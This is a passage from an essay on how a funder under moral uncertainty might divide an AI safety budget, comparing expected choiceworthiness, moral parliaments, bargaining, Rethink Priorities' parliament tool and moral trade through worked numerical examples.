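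The exchange rates implied by each bargain show the problem with the coin tosses. When the views bargain over both choices together, a point on the common-sense view counts as much as a point on the utilitarian view. When they bargain separately, it counts only 1/19 as much in the choice about killing and 19 times as much in the choice about money. Jenny would be using two exchange rates that differ by a factor of 361, whereas MEC uses the same rate for every choice.

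But MEC does this only if the rate stays fixed, and normalisation can change it. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out in a note that the normalised version of MEC has a small-worlds problem too. If Jenny equalises the two views' score ranges within each choice, the 1-point and 19-point differences become the same size, and she is indifferent between all her options. If she instead normalises across the four combinations, both ranges are already 20, so she lets two die and funds extinction-risk work.

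This weakens Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's original case for preferring MEC, because they favoured a normalised version. Jenny could normalise across every choice she will ever face, but then she would need the grand model that MEC was supposed to make unnecessary.

Under MEC, the funder also has to consider choices together when the value of one depends on another. If successful survival work makes suffering prevention more valuable, she can't score one without knowing what she will do about the other. But she would have this difficulty even if she were certain of one moral view.

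### Single grants and whole portfolios

Suppose the funder has two decisions to make about AI safety. She is paying for a training programme in alignment research and can choose either a general curriculum or one about avoiding near misses. She also has a grant to award, either to a team trying to prevent an AI takeover or to a small study of how AI systems might threaten one another. The numbers below are invented.

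| Decision | Upside-focused view prefers | Downside-focused view prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | General, by 1 point | Near misses, by 8 points |
| Grant | Takeover team, by 8 points | Study of threats, by 1 point |

If a 60/40 lottery settles each decision, the upside-focused view gets an expected 5.4 of the 9 points at stake on its scale, and the downside-focused view gets 3.6 of the 9 on its own. If they bargain over both decisions together, they can agree on the near-miss curriculum and the takeover team, which gives each view 8 points. A funder could find this deal by collecting applications and deciding on them together, but not by deciding on each as it arrives.

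Considering decisions together doesn't always help. If the funder has two identical budgets with the same opportunities and linear returns, one bargain over both produces the same shares as two separate bargains. Trading helps only when the views disagree about which decision matters more, or when one of the decisions can't be divided.

Plant's example of an indivisible decision is a student's choice of career. She has 40% credence in a view that prioritises existential risk and 60% in one that prioritises poverty. She can work in AI safety or international development, and she can donate to either cause. Dividing her career 60/40 would probably make her unsuccessful in both fields. If the views negotiate over her career and her donations together, she might specialise in one field and give much more to the other. For example, if her work is worth one and a half times as much as her donations,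 she could work in international development and donate everything to AI safety, which would divide her resources exactly 60/40 without a coin toss. If her work is worth ten times as much as her donations, no such combination comes close to 60/40.

Representatives can also trade influence now for influence later. An upside-focused representative might think the next few years will decide whether humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI. A downside-focused representative might prefer to wait until researchers know which near misses are likely. The downside-focused representative could let the other spend most of this year's money in return for most of next year's.

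Plant thinks the possibility of such trades would restrain the more probable view. In one of his cases, a diner has 60% credence that eating meat is permissible and 40% that it is seriously wrong. The more probable view could insist on the meat, but the other would then refuse to cooperate on some later choice. So the diner orders a salad, and in return may do more charity work than she otherwise would. The comparison with people who deal with each other repeatedly is helpful, but the threat is weaker here because moral views can't retaliate, so the diner would have to enforce the deal against herself.

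### Too narrow or too broad

Taking decisions separately can lead to a plan that is unacceptable on every view. Suppose a funder has equal credence in the upside-focused, downside-focused and present-people views, and her moral parliament votes on three grants one at a time.

| | Upside-focused view | Downside-focused view | Present-people view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Grant 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
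| Grant 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each grant wins two-thirds of the votes, so she makes all three, but on every view she would have done better to make none. If the delegates had voted on the whole package, they would have rejected it unanimously.

Newberry and Ord explain that a parliament considering one decision can't determine when a view's delegates should concede in return for a later gain, because the number of delegates depends only on credence. A single vote on the person's whole life would fully solve this problem, but it would be too complex to give much practical guidance.

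Thirty yes-or-no grant decisions allow more than a billion combinations. If the decisions are separable, the funder can apply one exchange rate to each grant in turn instead of comparing every combination. But to find the rate that a lifelong bargain would imply, she has to predict which decisions she will face and how much will be at stake for each view. Someone funding AI safety can hardly know what grants will be available in ten years.

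Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening a moral parliament for decisions that have real moral stakes and reasonably well-defined options. This is sensible advice about when to convene one, but it leaves open whether the funder's twenty applications are one decision or twenty.

Plant thinks the difficulty is no objection to bargaining in principle, since planning a life is complicated even for people who are morally certain. But a morally certain person can usually break a plan into parts and still get roughly the right result. Jenny has a 50% chance of killing someone if the bargaining is done part by part, and no chance if the bargaining covers the whole plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory must give roughly the same answer in a small model as in a grand one, and that the answer shouldn't depend on which small model the person happens to choose.

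### Choosing among the plans one can decide on

In his 2022 paper, Lloyd wrote that solving the problem would require a principled theory of where one choice ends and the next begins. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose one, which they call decisionism. On this view, a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. Nobody can decide today on everything she will do for the rest of her life, except perhaps someone about to die, so the model is nearly always smaller than the grandest one. But almost anyone in Jenny's position could decide on any of the four combinations. She should therefore bargain over both choices together, and so let two die and fund extinction-risk work.

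The proposal gives the right answer in Jenny's case, and it suits a theory meant to help people decide what to do. It works less well when the choices come at different times. Suppose Jenny learns about the $1 million only after she has chosen whether to kill. She couldn't have decided on a combination, so her views bargain over the killing alone, and under the marketplace's rules either option could be permissible. If she had heard about the money an hour earlier, killing would have been wrong. Any theory of what a person should do given her beliefs makes her duties depend on what she knows, but the news about the money gives Jenny no information about the people whose lives are at stake.

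A defender could answer that Jenny can adopt a conditional plan: follow the common-sense view now, and follow the utilitarian view when a decision comes up that matters more by utilitarian standards. This probably gives the right result whenever she can expect such a decision. It also brings back part of the forecasting problem, because she has to estimate how often the stakes will be high according to each view.

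Decisionism also makes the answer depend on how well a person can plan. A foundation with staff can decide on a five-year portfolio, while a busy donor may be able to decide on only one grant. The two could have the same credences and opportunities and still get different recommendations. That seems acceptable, since people with less time or ability often have to use cruder methods. It would be more worrying if a funder could choose the result by deciding how far ahead to plan. The natural remedy is for her to use the largest plan she can manage, but she may no longer accept that plan next year.

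### Can a person owe something to a view she no longer believes?

Suppose the funder has the same budget this year and next. This year, spending it all on survival work would do 9 points of good on the upside-focused view, while spending it all on suffering prevention would do 3 on the downside-focused view. Next year, the figures will be 3 and 9. To keep the example simple, suppose neither project matters on the other view. If she splits each year's budget 60/40 between survival work and suffering prevention, the two-year totals are 7.2 on the upside-focused view and 4.8 on the downside-focused view. If she spends all of this year's money on survival work and all of next year's on suffering prevention, the total is 9 on each view.

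Both representatives would accept the second plan if they could rely on it. But by next year, the money for survival will already have been spent. If the funder then divides the new budget 60/40, suffering prevention gets only 3.6 points over the two years, less than it would get without a deal. A downside-focused representative who foresaw this would refuse to concede anything now. So trades over time require some commitment even when the funder's credences stay the same.

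What she should do is less clear if her credences change. Suppose that by next year she has read more moral philosophy and her credence in the downside-focused view has fallen from 40% to 10%. The table shows the two-year totals.

| What the funder does | Upside-focused view | Downside-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no deal and divides each budget by her current credences | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Makes the deal and keeps it | 9 | 9 |
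| Makes the deal and then ignores it | 11.7 | 0.9 |
| Makes the deal and then repays only what the downside-focused view gave up | 11.3 | 2.1 |

Keeping the deal means spending a whole year's budget on a view that she now thinks is probably wrong. If she had made the same deal with another donor, she would have a strong reason to keep it, because that person gave something up relying on her word. A moral view can't rely on anyone, and she wrongs nobody by changing her mind. If her credence in the view had fallen to zero, keeping the deal would mean spending the money in a way she considered a waste.

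The better argument for keeping such promises is that a person who always breaks them can't make trades she has reason to want. She might get around this by stipulating that her imaginary representatives trust one another, much as Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates believe in a lottery that never takes place. But that would only hide the problem, because views that agreed to wait would still regularly lose out to views with urgent projects.

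Repayment seems a reasonable compromise. This year, the downside-focused view gave up 1.2 points of good, which is 40% of the 3 points the whole budget could have done. An extra 13% of next year's budget would make up for this. Added to the 10% that matches the funder's new credence, that would give the downside-focused view about 23%. It would end up no worse off than if it had never made the deal, and the funder would still spend most of the money on the view she now finds more plausible. But the downside-focused view would not get the gain that made waiting attractive.

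She could instead bind herself without relying on imaginary promises. For example, she could sign a contract this year for a suffering-prevention grant that starts next year, which would give a real person a claim to the money. But unless the contract allowed it, she couldn't move the money if new evidence showed that the project was ineffective.

If influence follows credence, some representatives also have a reason to keep the funder from learning. Plant imagines a philanthropist who has 40% credence in one view and 60% in another, and who expects further study to bring both to 50%. The second view's representative would lose influence, so it has reason to oppose the study. The example isn't quite coherent, because someone who expects to end up at 50% should be at 50% now, but the worry doesn't depend on that detail. Each representative is certain of its own view, so it sees no value in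 finding out which view is correct, and it will support study only if it expects to win the funder over. Susan, the doctor who could buy a letter explaining her own future moral conclusions, might therefore have a representative who voted against reading it. Plant suggests adding some undecided representatives, for whom learning would be valuable. That might give the right answer about the letter, but someone would have to decide how many to add.

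## What happens when the methods are run side by side?

The funder can work out by hand what each procedure recommends when there are two moral views and three projects, but she would need software for ten views and twenty projects. *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) introduced a website that does the calculations. The user fills an imaginary parliament with delegates for the worldviews she finds plausible, picks some projects and chooses a method for dividing the money.

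### How the tool scores projects

In the tool, a worldview is a set of weights, normally between 0 for no importance and 1 for full importance. The weights cover five things:

- Beneficiaries: how much humans and different kinds of animals matter.
- Population: how much people alive now, people who will exist soon and people in the far future matter.
- Type of effect: how much creating good things matters compared with preventing bad ones.
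- Type of value: how much pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice matter.
- Risk: how far to avoid projects that might fail or do harm.

The tool's Kantian, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to animals. She cares about justice but not about pleasure or pain, and is very risk-averse.

Each project's scale is the good it would do if it succeeded and all its benefits counted fully. The user also enters the share of the benefits in each category. Suppose a project has a scale of 1,000. Humans get 90% of the benefits, and birds and mammals get 10%. Half the benefits go to people alive today and half to future people. One worldview gives humans a weight of 1, birds and mammals 0.5, present people 1 and future people 0. If no other factor lowers the project's score, it is 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 475. The score also accounts for risk, using the probabilities that the project will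 achieve nothing, do far better than expected or backfire. A risk-averse worldview gives more weight to the bad outcomes.

The tool comes with 19 projects, which Rethink Priorities invented to bring out differences between worldviews, not to describe real charities. It offers eight methods. Six are familiar: My Favourite Theory, MEC, approval voting, the Borda count, Nash bargaining and the Moral Marketplace, which involves no trading in this tool. Ranked-choice voting repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first choices until one has a majority. Maximin chooses the division of the budget that makes the lowest score on any worldview as high as possible. Borda and ranked-choice voting select a single project, while the other methods can split the budget between projects.

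By default, a project's value grows with the square root of the amount spent on it. Users can make returns diminish faster, slower, or not at all. With the default setting, even MEC gives some money to every project with a positive average score.

### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey, about two-thirds of them identified most with utilitarianism, so utilitarians of various kinds got two-thirds of the seats. A quarter of those seats, or about a sixth of the parliament, went to negative utilitarians, who value avoiding suffering but not attaining pleasure.

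The delegates chose among nine projects: three on global health and poverty, three on animals and three on global catastrophes. The catastrophe projects were one on AI, one on pandemics and the Cassandra Fund, which raises public awareness of existential threats in order to get safety laws passed.

| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly favours the catastrophe projects |
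| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | All to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Something for each cause, but little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

The AI project is one of two winners under MEC but gets nothing under ranked-choice voting, although the delegates and estimates are the same. Rethink Priorities reports that the general pattern also holds without diminishing returns, so the square root doesn't cause all of the differences.

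The results also depend on factual assumptions, such as an intervention's scale. By default, the Cassandra Fund's scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project, yet most worldviews don't rank it highly. In a parliament with an equal number of delegates for each worldview, it does poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. If its scale is ten times larger than the default, MEC and Nash bargaining favour it, but approval voting doesn't. The worldview that counts only people alive today gives it the same score at either scale.

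A factor of ten is small compared with the uncertainty about how much good preventing extinction would do. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this and says it chose the default scales partly because they made the worldviews rank projects in intuitive ways. Because intuitions about the rankings helped set the inputs, the results are poor evidence about which projects are most cost-effective. They are better evidence that the methods differ, since every method started from the same scores.

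Rethink Priorities concludes that, given the worldviews popular among effective altruists, key factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral uncertainty. That may be true for a parliament of mostly consequentialist delegates. It would be harder to defend for one split between upside-focused and downside-focused views, because these can disagree about whether a project's success is good.

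### Six views on a pandemic budget

*Navigating donation dilemmas* (Clatterbuck, 2025) presents four more parliaments and a way for users to build their own by editing a spreadsheet. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* (Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues) covers one of the four, describing how a parliament of six worldviews with equal numbers of delegates would divide a grant for fighting COVID-19 among five projects. All five projects have the same scale, so the worldviews differ only in their values.

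They also published all the weights, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Multiplying the weights by the proportions gives the scores below. A project would score 100 under a worldview that gave full weight to everything the project did.

| Worldview and its priority | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach | Mask mandates | Air filtration | Antivirals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer (health of future societies) | 34.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 15.1 | 0.7 |
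| Utilitarian (total well-being) | 66.5 | 59.1 | 60.8 | 24.6 | 30.0 |
| Capabilities (freedom and resources to flourish) | 23.9 | 24.0 | 14.1 | 35.9 | 10.8 |
| Rule of Rescue (people in immediate danger) | 0.2 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 0.2 | 31.0 |
| Libertarian (personal choice) | 3.9 | 20.6 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Redress (making up for past injustice) | 4.9 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Average | 22.3 | 20.1 | 17.1 | 14.7 | 14.2 |

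Without diminishing returns, MEC gives the whole grant to vaccine research. Three-quarters of that project's total comes from two worldviews, the Utilitarian and the Social Engineer. The Borda count selects vaccine outreach, which all six worldviews rank among their top three. In the Moral Marketplace, each worldview funds its favourite, so the two vaccine projects get a third each, air filtration and antivirals get a sixth each, and mask mandates get nothing. Approval voting divides the grant between the two vaccine projects, but Clatterbuck and colleagues note that only half the voters approve of the result. Maximin spreads the money very evenly. My Favourite Theory gives no answer, because no worldview has more delegates than the others.

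Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that, with diminishing returns, MEC gives slightly more than half the money to vaccine projects, while maximin favours antivirals. On the scores above, the square-root setting gives vaccine research about 31% and outreach 25%, and a method that previously put everything into one project now funds all five.

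The table also shows that the tool still faces the problem of intertheoretic comparison. The top project under the Utilitarian worldview scores 66.5, while the top project under the Redress worldview scores only 9.7. Utilitarians value almost everything a project does, so they multiply its benefits by numbers close to 1, whereas more selective worldviews multiply them by several fractions. Under MEC, this gives the Utilitarian nearly seven times as much at stake, even though someone who cares about few things can care about them enormously.

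If we rescale the scores so that each worldview's favourite gets 100, vaccine outreach averages 63 and vaccine research 56. MEC without diminishing returns then moves the whole grant to outreach. The Borda count and the Moral Marketplace give the same results as before. MEC requires an exchange rate between worldviews, and the decision to measure every worldview's weights from 0 to 1 had already set one.

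### Charities, shrimp and movement building

Another parliament deals with global health charities. Rethink Priorities took three programmes that GiveWell had assessed, which provide malaria medicine, treatment for club foot, and contraception. It added Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families. Under GiveWell's moral weights, which leave out animals, Heifer scores 826 and the club foot programme scores 1,299. Heifer's score falls to 366 under weights that include farmed animals.

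When all the delegates use GiveWell's weights, MEC with diminishing returns gives Heifer about 18% of the money. If half the delegates also count farmed animals, Rethink Priorities' published scores imply that Heifer's share falls to about 11% under MEC and 5% under maximin. The 5% is exactly what the delegates who count animals would choose if they controlled the whole budget. All four charities score lower on these delegates' weights than on GiveWell's, so these delegates are always the least satisfied, and maximin picks the allocation they prefer. MEC gives the most influence to worldviews that assign large scores, whereas maximin can give complete control to the worldview that assigns the smallest.

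In the animal parliament, delegates divide money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. Rethink Priorities estimated that $1 million could affect 50 million chickens or 1.5 billion shrimp. The delegates disagree about risk and about each animal's capacity for welfare. One set of estimates puts this capacity at 0.46 for a chicken and 0.2 for a shrimp. Another set, based on features of the nervous system such as the number of neurons, puts it at 0.037 and 0.00088. Ignoring the chance that a project fails and doubts about whether the animals are conscious, shrimp projects do 13 times as much good as chicken projects on the first set of estimates, while chicken projects do 1.4 times as much good as shrimp projects on the second.

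With equal numbers of delegates for each worldview, shrimp win under both Borda and ranked-choice voting. Maximin gives everything to chickens, probably because the worldviews with low welfare estimates favour chickens and have by far the smallest scores. The Moral Marketplace, Nash bargaining and approval voting all spread the money. Nash bargaining differs from the marketplace only in that the delegates agree to move the money for fish to the other three groups.

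Such deals are fairly rare in the tool. Rethink Priorities suggests as a rule of thumb that worldviews will compromise on a project only if it is at least half as promising on each view as that view's favourite. The funder's broadly accepted work fails this test because it scores 4 on the upside-focused view, where survival work scores 10. Rethink Priorities also notes that worldviews that work against each other need much less common ground, so a deal between her two views is still possible.

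The parliament closest to AI safety has the fewest reported results. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* compares five ways to expand effective altruism, including AI safety videos and fellowships for people moving into AI safety careers. One of its worldviews, "AI Elites", is risk-tolerant and favors having a small number of highly committed people work mainly on AI. Rethink Priorities had no reliable data on how well such projects work, so it gave them similar scales. It doesn't endorse the model's conclusions and left users to explore the results.

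### Can a project score below zero?

The tool can represent sign-flipping options only if it allows negative scores. With its standard weights and proportions, a project that can't backfire can't score below zero, so a worldview that sees no value in such a project is indifferent to it. On the tool's website, for example, Rethink Priorities' scores for one consequentialist worldview range from 137 for a project called Lawyers for Chickens to 0 for a book vault.

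The chance of backfiring can produce a negative score, particularly on a risk-averse worldview, but it represents the risk that a project goes wrong. A downside-focused funder may object to survival work succeeding, so modeling her objection as a higher chance of backfiring would misrepresent her reasons.

Mask mandates score −0.2 on autonomy, the only negative input in the health care parliament, and 1.2 on general well-being. The Libertarian gives autonomy a weight of 1 and well-being a weight of 0.2, so the final score is −0.2 + 0.24 = 0.04. It would be negative if the Libertarian gave well-being no weight.

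Users can represent a sign-flipping option more directly by giving a project two separate effects. Survival work, for example, could have a benefit that matters to people who value flourishing and a harm that matters to people who want to prevent suffering. So the tool can represent the funder's problem, but Rethink Priorities' reported results don't test it, because they mostly concern projects that are valuable under some worldviews and useless under others.

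Two limits would remain. The tool's approval voting considers only divisions that spend the whole budget, because Rethink Priorities assumes that more money for a project is typically better. A delegate who thinks every project is harmful therefore can't vote to leave the money unspent. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that their model may not represent absolute prohibitions.

The funder's example shows how the methods treat an option that one view rates as good and the other as bad. The table below gives the shares for survival work, broadly accepted work and suffering-prevention work, in that order. MEC and maximin assume that a point is worth the same on both views, and Nash bargaining starts from the division in the Moral Marketplace.

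| Method | Shares with linear returns | Shares with square-root returns | Upside-focused and downside-focused scores with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 100%, 0%, 0% | 86%, 14%, 0% | 10.8, −3.5 |
| MEC | 100%, 0%, 0% | 49%, 39%, 12% | 9.5, 0.1 |
| Moral Marketplace | 60%, 0%, 40% | 52%, 19%, 29% | 8.9, 0.4 |
| Nash bargaining | 43%, 57%, 0% | 43%, 42%, 15% | 9.1, 0.6 |
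| Maximin | 0%, 83%, 17% | 3%, 53%, 44% | 4.6, 4.6 |

With linear returns, survival work gets anything from nothing to the whole budget, depending on the method. With square-root returns, MEC, the Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining all give it between 43% and 52%, and only My Favourite Theory leaves the downside-focused view worse off than if the funder had done nothing. Much of the compromise comes from the assumption about returns, which is a factual claim about the projects. A funder who gets a balanced portfolio from the tool can test whether it depends on diminishing returns by switching them off.

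Approval voting doesn't give a single answer here. With square-root returns and the tool's usual 80% threshold, the 60 upside-focused delegates approve every division worth at least 8.6 on their view, and the other 40 approve none of those. These divisions therefore tie at 60 votes each, and the result depends on how the user breaks the tie.

### Averaging over the methods

Since the methods disagree, a funder might average their recommendations. Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026, which does this to divide donations among charitable funds working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes, including risks from AI. Its model contains 14 worldviews and takes a weighted average of the recommendations from nine methods of combining them.

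The model estimates each fund's effects over six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and under eight attitudes to risk. Five of the 14 worldviews, which together have 30% of the credence, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. This helps keep far-future effects from determining the whole allocation. High risk aversion may still rule out support for some work on catastrophes under a worldview that gives the far future even 1% weight, because that work might accidentally make extinction more likely.

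The model also reduces the estimated cost-effectiveness of everything except AI work by 40%, since AI might kill everyone or make today's projects pointless. A Rethink Priorities staff member explained in the discussion of the fund that he chose this figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. He said that raising it to 90% would not move much more money to AI, because attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the methods of combining worldviews also affect the result. If so, to justify a much larger AI budget in this model, a funder would have to defend accepting a low chance of success for a large payoff, as well as argue that AI will make other work less valuable.

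But the model compares whole funds, and the 2024 parliament contains only one project specifically about AI. Neither compares slowing AI development with alignment research or with reducing conflict between developers. A funder choosing among these three would have to estimate for herself what each would achieve and how it would rate under each moral view.

Averaging gives some weight to every method, but it can also produce a division that is worse than an alternative on one view and no better on the other. In the funder's example with linear returns, the average of the five divisions in the table is about 61% for survival work, 28% for broadly accepted work and 11% for suffering prevention. This is worth 7.2 on the upside-focused view and −1.6 on the downside-focused view. Putting 53% into survival work and 47% into broadly accepted work would also be worth 7.2 on the first view, but −1.2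 on the second.

Someone also has to choose the methods and their weights. Replying to critics of the Cross-Cause Fund, a Rethink Priorities staff member said that the choice of methods was his. In Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues' *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, a member of the team that built the parliament said the right method depends on "what kind of community we want to be" and on which democratic ideals should govern decisions. That is a reasonable way for an organisation to choose, since its members have to live with the procedure, but a funder deciding alone has no members to treat fairly. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking people which methods they consider fair and having them rank the recommendations without knowing which method produced each. Such a survey could find the procedure that people are most willing to accept, but even a procedure they all prefer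 might lead them to act wrongly.

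## Is an option that every view accepts worth its lower payoff?

The funder can use figures she already has to calculate how much expected choiceworthiness she would give up by choosing a broadly accepted option. In the table below, a point is worth the same on both views, and the shortfall is how far an option's expected choiceworthiness falls below survival work's 4.

| Use of the budget | Upside-focused view | Downside-focused view | Expected choiceworthiness | Shortfall |
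|---|---|---|---|---|
| All survival work | 10 | −5 | 4 | 0 |
| Nash bargain from the proportional split (43% survival, 57% broadly accepted work) | 6.6 | −0.47 | 3.77 | 0.23 |
| 37.5% survival, 62.5% broadly accepted work | 6.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| All broadly accepted work | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Proportional split (60% survival, 40% suffering prevention) | 6 | −1 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The third row has the highest score the funder can reach without doing harm on either view, and it is a sixteenth below the best score. Moving the rest of the money to broadly accepted work lowers the score by another 0.15 and adds 3 points on the downside-focused view.

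These figures are losses only if one accepts the comparison of payoffs across moral views. Switching from survival work to broadly accepted work loses her 6 points on one view and gains her 8 on the other, but without an exchange rate between the views, there is no fact about whether the loss is bigger than the gain. But the proportional split is worse than the bargain on both views, so it is wasteful at any exchange rate.

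### Insurance against moral error

One reason to accept the lower payoff is aversion to moral risk. The value of survival work differs by 15 points depending on which view is correct, while that of broadly accepted work differs by only 1. Giving up 0.4 points to remove nearly all of that difference looks worthwhile, and the funder wouldn't have to be very cautious to do it. Under Buchak's theory of risk, she would prefer broadly accepted work if she weighted her 60% chance of being right about the upside-focused view as less than about 57%.

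But a bargain takes no account of factual risk, as the coin-toss objection from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. Suppose a campaign for an AI treaty would do either 50 points of good or 50 points of harm. If the chance of success is 54% by upside-focused standards and 53% by downside-focused ones, the campaign scores 4 and 3, the same as the broadly accepted work. Yet on both views it has more than a 45% chance of doing 50 points of harm. A funder who likes broadly accepted options because they feel safe has to check the range of possible results separately.

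### Trading with people who disagree

The case for compromise is stronger when the moral views belong to different people. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes trades that are possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both think well of.

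The trade doesn't require such an exact match. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 and still give $9,000 to gun control. The trade can also work if the two disagree about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then thinks the two opposing gifts together do as much good as $500 for their own side, and should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

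Trade could also change what the funder should do under MEC. Suppose another donor with an equal budget is certain of the downside-focused view and funds suffering prevention. If she funds survival work, their combined budgets are worth 10 on the upside-focused view and 0 on the downside-focused view, for an expected choiceworthiness of 6 given her credences. If both switch to broadly accepted work, the totals are 8 and 6, for an expected choiceworthiness of 7.2. She loses 0.4 points on her own budget and gains 1.6 on his. If she were certain of the upside-focused view, she would refuse that deal but accept one in which he moved all his money and she moved half of hers, which would bring the totals to 11 and 2.

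These deals avoid a problem that arises when one person bargains among her own moral views. Ord observes that two traders have a default, what each would do without the deal, and that moral uncertainty has nothing comparable. The funder had to choose a disagreement point for her imaginary representatives, but she can ask another donor what he plans to do without a deal.

People who make a moral trade may not tell each other the truth. Ord gives the example of Victoria, who agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each needs to know that the other is keeping the promise, and receipts or money held in escrow can help. They also need to know that the deal changed something, because Paul might have given up meat anyway. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this, and that such deals work best over short periods between people who trust each other's word.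 He adds that most forms of consequentialism would tell a person to break the deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer.

There has been little organised moral trade so far. Thousands of Americans used websites to swap votes between states in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In 2012, the website Repledge planned to pair equal donations to the Republicans and Democrats and send the money to charity instead. The Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on its founder's request for legal advice, and the site later closed without making any trades.

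Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. A donor could announce a harmful project just to be paid to drop it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that if some threats were carried out, the future could end up worse than nothing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues, more hopefully, that groups with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for complete control, and that people who want to reduce suffering could be among those who benefit.

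The risk of spending that cancels out is a good reason to trade with other donors, but it is a weak objection to MEC. If returns are linear, a funder who follows MEC never pays for projects that work against each other, while one who gives each view its own budget might. MEC can also account for opposition from other donors by lowering a project's score if they would undo some of its effects.

### What agreement can cost

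In the example, choosing the option that both views accept reduces the payoff very little, partly because the funder takes both views seriously. The next table changes only her credences.

| Credence in the upside-focused view | Survival work's score | Best score without harm on either view | Price of avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | None |
| 60% | 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
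| 99% | 9.85 | 6.19 | 3.66 |

At 50%, MEC also recommends broadly accepted work. At 99%, satisfying a view that is almost certainly wrong reduces what the funder could expect to achieve by more than a third. While insurance normally gets cheaper as the danger becomes less likely, requiring every view to accept the result sacrifices more as a view becomes less likely, because that view keeps its veto.

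How much the funder gives up also depends on how good the compromise is. A project worth only 1 on each view is broadly accepted too, but she would lose three of her four points by choosing it over survival work. Acceptance by every view is therefore a weak reason to choose a project unless it is also nearly as good as each view's favourite.

Bargaining theory doesn't favour a compromise regardless of its payoff either. In the example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, each view's favourite option is worth 1 to that view and 0 to the other, and a compromise worth 0.7 to both views wins at credences between 30% and 70%. By the same calculation, a compromise worth 0.55 would win only between 45% and 55%, and one worth less than 0.5 would never win.

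### Which views get a seat

Whether an option is broadly accepted depends on which views the funder consults. For any view, one can describe another that reverses all its scores. If she included the reverse of the upside-focused view, broadly accepted work would score −4 on it, and no option could beat doing nothing on both views. Few people hold such a contrived view, but some sincere views come close. For example, someone who thinks creating people is always wrong might object to reducing conflict between AI developers because it helps humanity survive.

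If every view must accept the outcome, one such seat can prevent the budget from achieving anything. Bargaining from the proportional split limits the damage, since the representative of an unlikely view controls little money. But that representative can still block a deal between the others. Suppose the funder has 1% credence in a third view, on which broadly accepted work scores −5, its representative's favourite project scores +10 and everything else scores 0. Suppose too that this project scores 0 on the other two views. Then no division of the budget that includes broadly accepted work improves on the proportional split for all three views, even if the others offer the third representative extra money. The upside-focused and downside-focused representatives, who speak for 99% of the funder's credence, would have to return to separate budgets.

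She could avoid this by letting any two representatives make a deal without the third's consent. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe their marketplace this way, with each representative free to use its own resources as it likes. But then their claim that the outcome must be acceptable to everyone would be false, because the third representative could end up worse off than if nobody had made a deal.

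Another solution is to exclude any view with less than, say, 1% credence. That protects the funder from the strangest views, but it brings back the counting problem. If she divided a view with 4% credence into five versions of 0.8% each, all five would lose their seats. It makes more sense to group views that score her options nearly the same and apply the threshold to each group. The threshold would still be arbitrary, and a project might be monstrous according to a view just below it. She can at least estimate how much payoff she would give up by adding a seat before deciding whether to add it. A view with 1% credence is easy to accommodate if it requires only a small change to a grant, but not if it requires her to fund nothing.

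A decision-maker should allocate seats in a moral parliament according to her own credences, not how many people hold each view. If she is certain a view is false, she has no reason to give it a delegate, even if millions of people hold it. She may still have good reasons to trade with its supporters or avoid provoking them.

### When even the sign is unknown

So far, we have assumed that the funder knows how good each project is on each view. Some people think nobody knows this, even roughly. Cluelessness is being unable to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an online essay by someone who had worked in the field for two years, argues that helping humanity survive might also spread factory farming through space or create vast numbers of suffering digital minds. It adds that even nearer effects are hard to foresee,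 citing Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, which may have increased the risk of extinction by helping to build a company with unclear aims.

Even without disagreement between moral views, two upside-focused funders with identical values might be unable to say whether a project makes a good future more likely. This happens when there are specific reasons to expect great good, specific reasons to expect great harm, and no sensible way to weigh them. Ignorance alone doesn't cause the problem, since unknown effects that are as likely to be good as bad cancel out in expectation.

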